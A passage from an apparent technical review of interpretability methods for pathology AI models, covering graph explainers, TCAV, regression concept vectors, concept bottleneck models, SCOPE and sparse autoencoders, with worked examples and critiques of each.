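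The separability scores show whether an explainer selects nuclei that differ between classes in ways a pathologist can recognise. This is useful to a pathologist, but it doesn't show that the network used those differences, because the scores are calculated without changing the graph and rerunning the network. For example, a program could pick the 50 largest nuclei whenever the network predicts "malignant" and the 50 smallest whenever it predicts "benign". If most predictions are correct, this program would score very well on nuclear size even if the network used only texture.

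Something similar could happen with a real explainer. Jaume and colleagues observed that GNNExplainer and the Grad-CAM methods highlighted the epithelium, the tissue that forms the glands, and ignored lymphocytes outside it. Lymphocytes are small in every class, so leaving them out widens the difference in average nuclear size between classes. The network might depend on the texture of the epithelial nuclei, and the explainer's output would still suggest that it uses their size.

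A low score doesn't prove that an explainer is unfaithful. GraphLRP came last among the four explainers here, but LRP was among the most faithful methods in the patch-removal tests on slide models. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and the versions of LRP differ.

### Removing the chosen nuclei

Jaume and colleagues decided against using fidelity, a score based on changes in the prediction, partly because GNNExplainer already searches for nuclei that preserve the prediction. This is a good reason not to test it by keeping those nuclei, but researchers can remove them instead. Abdous, Abdollahzadeh and Rohban (2023), in *KS-GNNExplainer*, compute

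$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i]-\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i^{\,1-m_i}=y_i]\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of graphs, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for the full graph and $\hat{y}_i^{\,1-m_i}$ is the prediction without the chosen nuclei. Abdous and colleagues define $y_i$ as the original prediction, so the first term is always 1 and fidelity is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes. This is different from the fidelity of a surrogate model.

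KS-GNNExplainer reached a fidelity of 0.63 on BRACS and 0.68 on BACH, another breast tissue dataset, compared with 0.28 and 0.32 when only the original GNNExplainer's objective was used. It explains several graphs of the same class together and favours similar explanations for them. Its objective also rewards a large gap between the effects of removing the most and the least important nuclei. This is close to what fidelity measures, which partly explains the high scores.

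GNNExplainer's low fidelity doesn't necessarily mean that the nuclei it selected are irrelevant. The method is optimized to find a set of nuclei sufficient for the model's prediction, while removing them tests whether the set is necessary.

On a third dataset, Abdous and colleagues checked whether the nuclei each method marked as important were tumour nuclei. The two methods were almost equal, with a macro-F1 of 0.697 for KS-GNNExplainer and 0.687 for GNNExplainer. This check alone would not have shown the large difference in fidelity.

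Removing nuclei can also create unnatural graphs. The CGExplainer experiments suggest that this is a problem when many nuclei are removed, although Abdous and colleagues argue that it often isn't, because the training graphs already vary widely in size and structure. In the CGExplainer experiments, Jaume and colleagues compared each explanation with the same number of nuclei chosen at random from the same image. With two classes, the network tended to classify these random sets as normal or benign. The cross-entropy for the random sets was 0.02 for normal and benign tissue but 3.14 for malignant tissue, which corresponds to a typical probability of only about 4% for the correct class.

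A malignant prediction can change simply because most of the nuclei have been removed. As with patches, a fair control removes the same number of randomly chosen nuclei of the same cell type, and researchers should report fidelity separately for each class.

### Attributing a prediction to named features

Selecting the important nuclei doesn't show which of their properties mattered. Weers, Berger and colleagues (2025) address this in *From Pixels to Histopathology* by giving a graph network only named features and applying integrated gradients to each one. Each node in their whole-slide graph is a region of similar tissue instead of a single nucleus. A region has 191 features: 93 for texture, shape and brightness, 21 for size and colour, and 77 for its nuclei, such as the density and size of each cell type.

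Integrated gradients assigns each feature in each region a share of the difference between the network's output for the slide and its output for a baseline input. For one stage 2 breast cancer, the most influential features included a high density of dead nuclei and a lack of non-cancerous ones. Weers and colleagues note that pathologists use these features too.

For another stage 2 cancer, one of the most important features was the average size of nuclei that the software had not assigned to any type. The biological meaning of this feature is unclear because these nuclei could belong to an unusual kind of cell, or they could be blurred or badly segmented.

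The network's limited accuracy also makes these explanations hard to use as evidence about cancer stage, even if they are faithful to the network. Its AUC for breast cancer stage was 0.672, compared with 0.698 for a model using UNI2 embeddings. Its balanced accuracy was 27%, only slightly above the 25% from always predicting the same one of four stages.

Weers and colleagues don't report changing the highlighted features and rerunning the network. This would be easy because a researcher can edit the density of dead nuclei directly in the input. But many features are linked, so raising that density without changing the region's texture could create an input that matches no real tissue. The edited values should therefore stay within combinations found on real slides.

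The baseline also affects the result. With a baseline of all zeros, integrated gradients would compare the real tissue with tissue whose nuclei have zero size. Using the average features of benign tissue instead would show what distinguishes this slide from a typical benign one.

### Node features learned from image crops

The advantage of a fixed vocabulary disappears if the node features come from another neural network. CGExplainer used 16 measurements of shape, texture and colour for each nucleus, plus its position. When Jaume and colleagues compared explainers, they replaced these measurements with the output of an image network applied to a 72-pixel-wide crop around each nucleus. At 40×, the crop is 18 µm wide, enough to include neighbouring nuclei, connective tissue and the colour of the stain.

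Nuclear size was therefore not an input in that study. The explainers could show which crops mattered, but not whether the network used the size of the nucleus, its texture or the tissue beside it. Abdous and colleagues also used crops. Weers and colleagues kept named features but used a learned image embedding to decide which neighbouring regions to merge, so the embedding still influences the graph.

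Named features need not make a graph model less accurate. Öğüt, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2026), in *GrapHist*, trained graph networks with either 96 named features per nucleus or UNI embeddings of nuclear crops. These are the macro-F1 scores on three breast cancer datasets:

| Dataset | Named features | UNI crop embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| BACH | 38.4% | 29.0% |
| BRACS | 21.6% | 20.0% |
| BreakHis | 55.8% | 76.3% |

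Neither kind of feature was consistently better, but the comparison is a weak test of UNI. The crops were typically only 20 pixels wide and were enlarged to 224, which made them blurry and unlike UNI's training patches. The scores also varied by up to 10 points between runs, and Öğüt and colleagues report that both networks overfitted.

GrapHist first learned from 11 million unlabeled cell graphs by reconstructing masked features of nuclei from the surrounding nuclei. It then reached 69.2% on BACH and 60.3% on BRACS. Its input consists of named features, but the classifier receives the embeddings GrapHist learned from them, so an explanation still has to trace the prediction back to the original features.

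### Why a graph explanation doesn't transfer to an image model

GrapHist also scored higher than two medium-sized image models that Öğüt and colleagues trained on the same breast tissue. This shows that nuclei and their links contain enough information for good predictions, but not that the image models used them. GrapHist discards all the tissue between the nuclei, including collagen, whereas an image model could use that tissue and reach similar accuracy. Explaining GrapHist would not reveal this difference.

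Researchers can connect the two kinds of model by training a graph network to imitate an image model rather than predict the label. *Cellular-Communication-Level Interpretability for Pathology Foundation Models via Graph Distillation on Microenvironment* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains G-Interp to reproduce the patch embeddings of Phikon-v2, UNI2 or Virchow2, and uses its attention weights as importance scores for cells and the links between them.

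G-Interp has a second branch, an ordinary image network that receives the whole patch. In one version, a learned gate sets how much each branch contributes, and it tends to give more weight to the image branch where there are few cells, such as in fat or stroma. The cell and link weights therefore describe only part of how G-Interp imitates the original embedding. Xiao and colleagues compare the combined model with one that has only the image branch, but not with one that has only the graph. That comparison would show how much of the original embedding a cell graph can reproduce.

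They tested the original image models directly by covering the cells with the highest attention in each patch and measuring how much the foundation model's embedding changed. For all three models, the embedding changed more than when they covered the same percentage of random cells or of cells with the lowest attention.

This is better evidence than good imitation alone, but cell size may explain part of the effect. Attention was higher for cancer cells deep inside the tumour, and cancer nuclei are often large, so covering them may hide more of the image. Covering equal areas would control for cell size. Also, the test measures changes in the embedding, not in a diagnosis.

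## Testing named concepts inside the model

Covering a cell hides its size, colour and position together. To test a single named property, such as crowded nuclei, researchers can leave the image unchanged and shift the model's activations in a direction that represents that property. If the prediction changes, the model may be using the property. Researchers call such a property a concept and can define it with example images, measurements or, in some recent models, just its name.

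### TCAV step by step

The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced for image classifiers in general. To test whether a network uses crowded nuclei when it predicts "high-grade", a researcher would do the following:

1. Collect patches that clearly show crowded nuclei, and a second set of random patches. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 concept images.
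2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations (the internal numbers) at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept vector $\mathbf{v}$.
5. For each high-grade patch, compute how fast the class score rises when the activations move slightly along $\mathbf{v}$.
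6. Report the share of high-grade patches for which the score rises.

In symbols, steps 5 and 6 are

$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot\mathbf{v},\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X: S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

Here $f(x)$ contains the activations for patch $x$, and $X$ is the set of high-grade patches. The rest of the network, $h$, turns the activations into the class score. The first four steps are a linear probe, and the last two also use the classifier, which a probe leaves out.

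Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) compares 20 runs for each concept with 20 runs in which a random set replaces the concept images. It corrects for testing seven concepts and reports how far each concept's average score lies from the random average. It also holds out a quarter of each image set to check how well the linear classifier separates the two sets.

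A single run gives very little evidence that the model uses a concept. If the network is linear after the tested layer, as it often is when that layer is the last one, the gradient is the same for every patch. The score is then always 0% or 100%, and a random vector has an equal chance of getting either. *α-TCAV* (2026) makes a related criticism, that counting only the sign of the derivative gives overconfident scores that can vary widely between runs.

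### A score of 100% for a concept the model ignores

Passing the significance test shows that the vector behaves differently from random ones. The vector may still not represent the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ for nuclear size and $a_2$ for crowding, and the class score is $2a_1$. The gradient is then (2, 0) for every patch. If the vector for crowded nuclei is (0.6, 0.8), every derivative is

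$$2\times 0.6+0\times 0.8=1.2$$

TCAV reports 100%, although the model ignores crowding completely. Repeating the test with other random patches would give similar vectors and the same answer.

This vector can arise in two ways. One is that the crowded patches also have larger nuclei. If their activations average 3 higher for size and 4 higher for crowding than those of the random patches, the direction from the random average to the crowded average is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1.

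The linear classifier can also tilt the vector by itself. Suppose the two sets have the same average nuclear size and differ only in average crowding, but within each set, patches with larger nuclei tend to be less crowded, with a correlation of −0.75 between two equally variable activations. The classifier can separate the sets better if it also uses nuclear size, because a given amount of crowding is more unusual when the nuclei are large. The least-squares direction is proportional to (0.75, 1), which is again (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to unit length.

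Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) studied this second problem in *Navigating Neural Space* and proposed using the difference between the two average activations as the concept vector. In the second case this gives (0, 1), and the derivative is correctly zero. In the first case it still gives (0.6, 0.8), because the examples mix the two properties.

To compare the two kinds of vector, Pahde and colleagues added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of melanoma. They ran each image with and without the concept to see which way the activations moved. At every layer they tested, the difference of averages matched this direction better than the classifier's vector did, even though the classifier's vector separated the images better. High accuracy in step 3 therefore doesn't guarantee a good concept vector.

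*Cause and Effect* (2021) reports a failure in a network trained on captioned images, where the caption "cat" conflicted with the class "dog" by design. Moving along the vector for the "cat" caption still raised the "dog" score for every sample tested. TCAV can work, since Kim and colleagues had found that it closely tracked the truth in a dataset they built to check it. But we can't tell from the TCAV score alone whether the method has worked in a given case.

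The TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. With a vector of roughly (0.01, 1), the derivative in the two-activation example would be only 0.02, but the TCAV score would still be 100%. Reporting the average derivative next to the score shows how large the effect is.

Innani and colleagues list support for "causal probing" among TCAV's strengths. This is true in a narrow sense, since a positive derivative shows that the class score rises with a small step along the concept vector. But it remains uncertain whether crowding the nuclei in a real patch would move the activations along that vector.

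### Controls for a concept vector

The most useful precaution is to match the two sets of images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking all of them from one class, because otherwise the vector also captures other features that differ between classes. To test for crowding, one would compare crowded and uncrowded patches from high-grade tumours only, preferably with nuclei of similar size.

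Sorting other images along a concept vector is a quick way to spot unintended features that the vector captures. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes along a vector trained on pictures of chief executives, and the three closest to the "CEO" concept were all pinstripes. A pathologist could likewise look at the patches furthest along a "crowded nuclei" vector and check whether they have anything else in common.

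A correlated control concept shows how much of the result another property could explain. In the two-activation example, the vector for nuclear size is (1, 0), with a derivative of 2. Subtracting the part of the crowding vector that points in this direction leaves

$$(0.6,\,0.8)-0.6\times(1,\,0)=(0,\,0.8)$$

and the derivative falls from 1.2 to 0. The apparent effect of crowding came entirely from nuclear size. With real activations, the control vector is only an estimate too, so subtracting it can leave some nuclear size behind or remove some crowding. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) develops a way of separating correlated concept vectors after training.

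*Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that vectors for the same concept at two layers can have different effects on the network, so it is important to test several layers. An effect that appears at only one of them deserves less confidence. The paper also reports that concept vectors can depend on where in the image the concept appears. The melanoma audit uses two layers in each of three architectures and averages the activations over image positions.

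The vector should also separate crowded from uncrowded patches at a hospital that supplied no examples. If most of the crowded patches come from a hospital that stains its slides dark, the vector will partly encode the stain. Taking both kinds of patch from the same hospitals reduces this problem. The researcher can then test the vector at a new hospital and check that the TCAV result holds there.

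None of these controls helps if the concept has no single direction. TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate the concept from everything else. This assumption fails for a concept such as "unusual cell density", which includes both very sparse and very crowded patches. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes an alternative that represents a concept as a region with a curved boundary.

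### Regression concept vectors

Nuclear size is a matter of degree, so sorting patches into "large nuclei" and "random" throws information away. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, fit a regression instead:

$$c_j\approx\mathbf{v}\cdot\Phi(x_j)$$

Here $c_j$ is a measurement from patch $x_j$, such as average nuclear area, and $\Phi(x_j)$ contains the patch's activations. The regression concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ points in the direction that increases the predicted area fastest. The sensitivity of a patch is the derivative of the predicted tumour probability along $\mathbf{v}$.

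Graziani and colleagues summarise the sensitivities of all the patches in a bidirectional relevance score:

$$\mathrm{Br}=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

$R^2$ comes from the regression, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. With an $R^2$ of 0.6, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, Br is 1.2. If the standard deviation were 0.4, Br would be 0.3. A positive score means that larger values of the measurement push the prediction towards tumour. Dividing the scores by the largest absolute score then scales them to between −1 and 1.

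They applied this to a network that classified lymph node patches as tumour or normal with 92% accuracy. For the concepts, they used 300 patches of breast tissue in which the nuclei had already been outlined, and measured the size, shape and texture of the nuclei. They repeated the analysis 30 times and tested whether the scores differed from those expected for random directions:

| Nuclear measurement | p-value, TCAV | p-value, Br |
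|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Texture: contrast | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Texture: correlation | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Texture: angular second moment (uniformity) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Eccentricity (how elongated the nuclei are) | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Euler number (pieces minus holes) | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Contrast, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, pushed predictions towards tumour, with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Correlation, which measures how closely the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related, pushed them towards normal, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. Graziani and colleagues note that this fits the Nottingham grading system, in which abnormally dark nuclei are a sign of cancer.

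The result is weaker evidence that the network uses contrast than it first appears. The concept patches had no tumour labels, so the researchers couldn't compare patches of the same class. The vector for contrast may therefore include other features that distinguish tumours. Contrast also had the strongest simple correlation with the network's prediction, at 0.41, and Graziani and colleagues note that their scores mirror these correlations.

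Br has a further weakness. It is meant to improve on TCAV by taking the size of the sensitivities into account, but dividing the mean by the standard deviation cancels their overall size. Suppose the activations feed directly into a logistic output with weights $\mathbf{w}$. For a patch with predicted probability $p$, the sensitivity is

$$p(1-p)\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

The factor $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is the same for every patch, so it cancels in the ratio $\hat\mu/\hat\sigma$, apart from its sign. The ratio then has the same magnitude for every concept, and Br ranks the concepts only by $R^2$. At this layer, Br therefore measures how well each concept is encoded, and a concept with almost no effect on the prediction could rank first.

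As with any probe, $R^2$ needs to be measured on held-out patients, but Graziani and colleagues don't say whether they held out any patches. Overfitting is a particular risk here because they had only 300 patches, while the last convolutional layer of a ResNet101 like theirs has about 100,000 activations.

The same method can test cell arrangement, because the measurement can be any number, including the value of the pair correlation function at 20 µm. To separate arrangement from crowding and nuclear size, a researcher could predict the pair correlation from those two properties, then fit the vector to the residual. Pahde and colleagues' remedy also applies, with each entry of the vector set to the covariance between one activation and the measurement.

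### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Unlike TCAV and regression vectors, which examine a trained model, a concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. Its first stage turns an image into a list of concept scores, and its second stage predicts the label from those scores alone. If the second stage is linear, each concept contributes its score multiplied by a weight, and the contributions add up to the log-odds of the prediction. A user can also change a score and see how the prediction changes.

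Early versions needed experts to label the concepts in every training image. Newer ones use vision-language models, which learn from captioned images and place images and text in one embedding space. The similarity between a patch and the phrase "necrotic areas" then serves as the concept score, without labels.

Leakage occurs when a concept's score also carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose patches without necrosis score 0.30 for necrosis if they come from hospital A and 0.32 if they come from hospital B. A classifier with a large enough weight on this score can use the gap to distinguish the hospitals, and the explanation will attribute the result to necrosis.

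If both stages are linear, the names of the concepts may not matter at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that when the concept scores are $W_c f(x)$ and the class scores are $W_f$ times those, the whole model reduces to

$$W_fW_c\,f(x)=W f(x)$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier. Suppose the "necrosis" score is $a_1+a_2$ and the "fat" score is $a_1-a_2$. A second stage that adds the two gives $2a_1$, the class score from the earlier example. The explanation would credit necrosis and fat, but any other pair of names would fit just as well.

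Tapli and colleagues found that linear concept models reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a collection of everyday photographs, even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Such a model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that its concepts mean what their names suggest. The researchers recommend comparing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones as a standard test, and they add a nonlinear step to the first stage so that the two stages can't merge into one.

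The nonlinear step solves the algebraic problem, but concept scores may still be misnamed because the first stage learns to reproduce a vision-language model's scores, including its mistakes. Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a set of concepts before training by measuring whether each image strongly activates only a few of them. This can expose irrelevant concepts, but it doesn't establish that a score measures the concept it is named after.

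### Concept MIL: text-named concepts for whole slides

In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), Sun, Tessier and colleagues applied this approach to slides with a model called Concept MIL. They asked GPT-4o for visual features of tumour tissue and had a pathologist refine the list. CONCH then scored every patch by its similarity to phrases such as "an H & E image of enlarged nuclei".

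Some scores were wrong. For example, patches full of fat cells scored highly for "fibrous tissue". To remove concepts with wrong scores, Sun and colleagues showed a pathologist five high-scoring tumour patches for each concept. This is a sensible filter, but it can't show whether low-scoring patches lack the concept, or whether the score reflects another feature that usually appears with it.

The model has two branches. An ordinary attention model selects the 20 patches with the most attention, and a linear concept branch makes the prediction from the concept scores of those patches. Concept $c$ contributes

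$$\kappa_c=w_c\,\beta_c\sum_{j=1}^{20} f_{jc}$$

to the log-odds, where $f_{jc}$ is its score in patch $j$, $w_c$ is a fixed weight, and $\beta_c$ is a weight that a small network sets separately for each slide.

These contributions add up exactly, but they leave out how the model chose the patches. Sun and colleagues trained the branches separately to see how much each one could do. These are the AUCs on CAMELYON16 and on PANDA, a collection of more than 10,000 prostate biopsies:

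| Model | CAMELYON16 | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Image branch only | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Concept branch only | 0.688 | 0.955 |
| Both branches | 0.916 | 0.977 |

On CAMELYON16, the concept branch alone had an accuracy of 62%, about the same as calling every slide normal. Most of the full model's success there depends on an attention model that uses no named concepts. This makes sense for small metastases, because finding the right 20 patches is most of the task. In slides with tumours, 87% of the selected patches lay within the tumour. On PANDA, the concept scores did well on their own.

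The choice of concepts also limits what the explanation can reveal. One of the 13 concepts for CAMELYON16 is "tumor cells", and one of the 14 for PANDA is "neoplastic cells", which means the same thing. A high contribution from either adds little information beyond the prediction itself.

Three pathologists looked at the selected patches for ten slides from each dataset and chose the five most important concepts. Sun and colleagues compared their choices with the model's top five. The last row below is what two people would share on average if both picked five concepts at random:

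| Average share of the top five in common | CAMELYON16 | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Model and a pathologist | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Two pathologists | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Two random choices | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Agreement between the model's concepts and those of pathologists was no better than chance on PANDA and only modestly better on CAMELYON16, although Sun and colleagues conclude that the two align. Agreement would only measure how plausible the explanation is, not whether the model uses those concepts. The pathologists were more helpful in spotting errors. For each of the four misclassified slides, at least two of the three pathologists were unsure about the model's prediction.

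Kapse, Pati and colleagues (2025), in *GECKO*, also use CONCH to score named concepts. They train a concept branch and an image branch to produce matching descriptions of each slide. The concept branch can classify slides without labels by selecting the class whose concepts score highest. One version that uses labels averages the two branches' predictions, so a concept-based explanation covers only half of that prediction.

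### Sparse concept attribution

Concept MIL needs a short list of concepts chosen for one task. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, wanted to explain a classifier without deciding in advance what it might use. Their method, SCOPE, works as follows:

1. Collect 989 descriptive terms from the captions of a large set of pathology images, leaving out diagnoses such as "carcinoma". Embed each term with PathGen-CLIP-L, a vision-language model for pathology.
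2. Train an ordinary attention model on PathGen-CLIP-L patch embeddings, with a linear classifier at the end.
3. Rewrite each slide embedding as a sum of a few concept embeddings, about 25 per slide.
4. Multiply the amount of each concept by the classifier's response to it.
5. Average these contributions over many slides, and have a language model turn the result into one to three sentences about each class.

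Step 3 looks for amounts $\mathbf{u}$, none of them negative, that minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{C}\mathbf{u}-\tilde{\mathbf{z}}\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert_1$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{C}$ are the concept embeddings and $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ is the slide embedding, adjusted because images and text occupy different parts of the embedding space. The penalty sets most amounts to zero, so similar concepts have to compete. Step 4 then splits the log-odds for the class:

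$$\ell=\sum_k u_k\,(\mathbf{c}_k\cdot\mathbf{w})+\rho+b$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias, and the residual $\rho$ is everything the concepts fail to capture. Suppose the log-odds are 2.0, with 0.9 from "keratinization", −0.3 from "papillary architecture", 0.1 from the bias and 1.3 from the residual. Most of the prediction then comes from the residual, which the named concepts don't explain. The sum would be exact even for concepts unrelated to histopathology, because the residual includes whatever is left.

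Lazard and colleagues tested how much the residual matters by leaving it out. The average AUROC over seven tasks fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, although the AUROC for identifying basal-like breast cancer fell from 0.92 to 0.86. The concept part therefore retains most of the information that separates the classes. Repeating the test with unrelated terms would show how much this result depends on the terms being about pathology.

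### How well the explanations match known pathology

The seven tasks cover six organs and include telling two types of lung cancer apart and recognising lobular breast cancer. For 11 of the classes, a pathologist approved a short description based on the medical literature. A language model then compared each generated explanation with this description. The F1 score combines the share of the explanation's claims that were correct with the share of the known features that it mentioned:

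| Method | Average AUROC | Average F1 of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | | 0.09 |
| Similarity to all 989 concepts, patch by patch | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Sparse concepts, patch by patch | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| SCOPE | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The second row shows that a pathology model that predicts from named concepts can be fairly accurate even when its explanations are not significantly better than random ones. Keeping only the 25 most similar concepts in each patch raised the F1 score to 0.31, and sparse decomposition raised it further. SCOPE did about as well as the patch-by-patch version and took 5.5 milliseconds per slide instead of about 66 seconds.

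A pathologist graded 47 of the explanations, and the grades correlated strongly with the language model's (0.87). Some of this agreement comes from pooling very poor methods with much better ones. For SCOPE alone, the average F1 was 0.44 by the pathologist's grades and 0.52 by the language model's, so the language model's grades are probably somewhat too high.

With the same method, the F1 score depended heavily on the vision-language model. It was 0.50 for PathGen-CLIP-L, 0.27 for MUSK and 0.22 for CONCH, although all three classified slides well. CONCH's low score is a reason for caution about Concept MIL and GECKO, which rely on it, though their short lists of concepts leave less room for confusion than a bank of 989 concepts.

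Explanations also changed between groups of patients. When Lazard and colleagues applied the TCGA-trained models to slides from another collection, CPTAC, the F1 score held up for both types of lung cancer but fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for basal-like breast cancer and from 0.43 to 0.27 for a genetic subtype of colorectal cancer. The last two groups were smaller and may not have contained all the known features.

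A feature can be missing from the explanation because the concept list has no term for it. For example, one of SCOPE's explanations for lobular breast cancer included scar-like tissue and the look of individual cells, but not the typical single-file strands. The list lacked close equivalents for five of the concepts in the reference description. Adding those five raised the class's F1 score from 0.54 to 0.69. The original explanation therefore doesn't show that the model ignores how the cells are arranged.

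The F1 score measures agreement with textbooks, not whether the model uses the named features. Lazard and colleagues present SCOPE as a way to generate hypotheses for experts to check, and they applied it to 26 more molecular tasks for this purpose. For HPV-positive head and neck cancer, it correctly suggested many lymphocytes, but it also described a pattern typical of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The most common error the pathologist found was naming features that don't belong in the organ.

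### When the sum is right and the name is wrong

Suppose a concept model computes the log-odds of "normal" as three times the "fibrous tissue" score, minus 1. A patch of pure fat gets a "fibrous tissue" score of 0.8, as could happen with the CONCH error described above. The log-odds are 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, a probability of 80%, and the explanation lists a contribution of 2.4 from fibrous tissue. This explanation is faithful to the model's final step but wrong about the patch, which contains no fibrous tissue.

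A concept model's explanation of its final step is faithful if the prediction depends only on the listed scores and the reported contributions add up to it. This doesn't show that each score measures the concept it is named after. Training may even make the scores worse measures of those concepts if it rewards the first stage for producing scores that predict the label.

Lazard and colleagues tested the scores directly for 200 concepts in kidney tissue. For each one, they collected 200 images whose captions mentioned the concept and 200 whose captions didn't:

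| How the concept is scored | Average AUROC for the right concept | Average number of concepts that also predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.731 | 83.0 |
| Sparse decomposition | 0.582 | 1.9 |

The similarity score for "clear cytoplasm" identified the right images with an AUROC above 0.88. But the scores of many other concepts rose with it, including the unrelated "clear nucleus", so a classifier could easily give its weight to the wrong one. Sparse decomposition removed most of these false matches, but the score for the right concept was then only slightly better than guessing. A concept may therefore be informative in an explanation of a whole class even when its score on a single patch is not.

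Captions are an imperfect standard because they may leave out something visible. PathGen-CLIP-L was also trained on captions from the same collection as the test images, so the scores could be less accurate on new slides.

Measured concepts are easier to check than text concepts. SI-MIL, the model that inspired Concept MIL, uses 205 measurements of nuclei and their arrangement instead of text. Sun and colleagues criticise SI-MIL for inheriting the segmentation software's errors and for being hard to read. But nuclear area has a definition, so anyone can compare the software's value with a pathologist's outline. This is harder with a text score, because its meaning depends on what the vision-language model learned from its captions.

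Researchers can still test a text score against measurements. In Concept MIL, "disorganized cells" was among the five concepts the model used most for lymph node tumours. The name suggests cell arrangement, but the score may respond to large, dark nuclei. A researcher could select patches with similar cell density, nuclear size and stain, and check whether the score varies with the pair correlation function or the clustering coefficient. If it varies with neither, a pathologist should look at what distinguishes the high-scoring patches before concluding that the model uses cell arrangement.

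## Finding features without naming them first

A test of named concepts can only find concepts that researchers listed in advance. SCOPE missed the single-file strands of lobular breast cancer because they were not on its list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list because it learns features from the vision model's embeddings. Researchers then work out what each feature means.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an embedding

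A single number in an embedding often responds to several properties. In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) inspected all 384 numbers in the embeddings of PLUTO, an encoder from the company PathAI. One number was higher for larger cells, for purple backgrounds and for cells that weren't elongated.

An SAE rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, which is usually much larger than the embedding. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds the active features together to reconstruct the embedding:

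$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_d\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the embedding, $\mathbf{z}$ contains the activations, and each column of $\mathbf{W}_d$ is the direction of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero. *SCALE* (2026), which edits whole slides, uses this form to rewrite 1,536 numbers as 12,288 features. Training minimises

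$$L=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

averaged over many patches. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations and pushes most of them to zero. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest activations for each patch and sets the rest to zero. In BatchTopK, $k$ is only an average, so a complicated patch can use more features than a simple one.

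Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, for nuclear size and crowding, and the dictionary has three features. Their directions are (1, 0) for size, (0, 1) for crowding and (0.6, 0.8) for a combination of the two. A patch with the embedding (3, 4) then has two exact decompositions:

| Features used | Activations | Reconstruction | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and crowding | 3 and 4 | (3, 4) | 7 |
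| Combination | 5 | (3, 4) | 5 |

The L1 penalty favours the combination because its sum is lower, and TopK with $k=1$ allows only the combination. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activation, which TopK doesn't do. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is $(5-z)^2+z$, which is lowest at $z=4.5$, so the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6).

The example also shows why sparse features can mix properties. If large nuclei and crowding usually occur together in the training tissue, representing both with one feature is sparser than using two. A pathologist might call that feature "crowded nuclei" without noticing that it also encodes nuclear size.

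### From training to a name

1. Run the frozen encoder on a large, varied set of patches and store the embeddings from one layer. Keep all of a patient's patches on the same side of the training split.
2. Train the SAE. On held-out patches, measure how much of the embeddings' variance it reconstructs, and count the dead features, which never activate.
3. For each feature, collect the patches that activate it most, along with some that activate it weakly.
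4. Ask pathologists what these patches have in common.
5. Compare the activations with measurements such as cell counts, on new patients.
6. Delete or scale the feature and rerun the classifier.

Step 3 includes weakly activating patches because a feature's top ten patches may all show lymphocytes while the next ten thousand show any dark, dense tissue. Step 4 takes a lot of experts' time. In radiology, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) gives this job to a vision-language model, which can also misname features. The first five steps can show that a feature is encoded and has a sensible description, but only the sixth tests whether a classifier uses it.

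### Choices that change the dictionary

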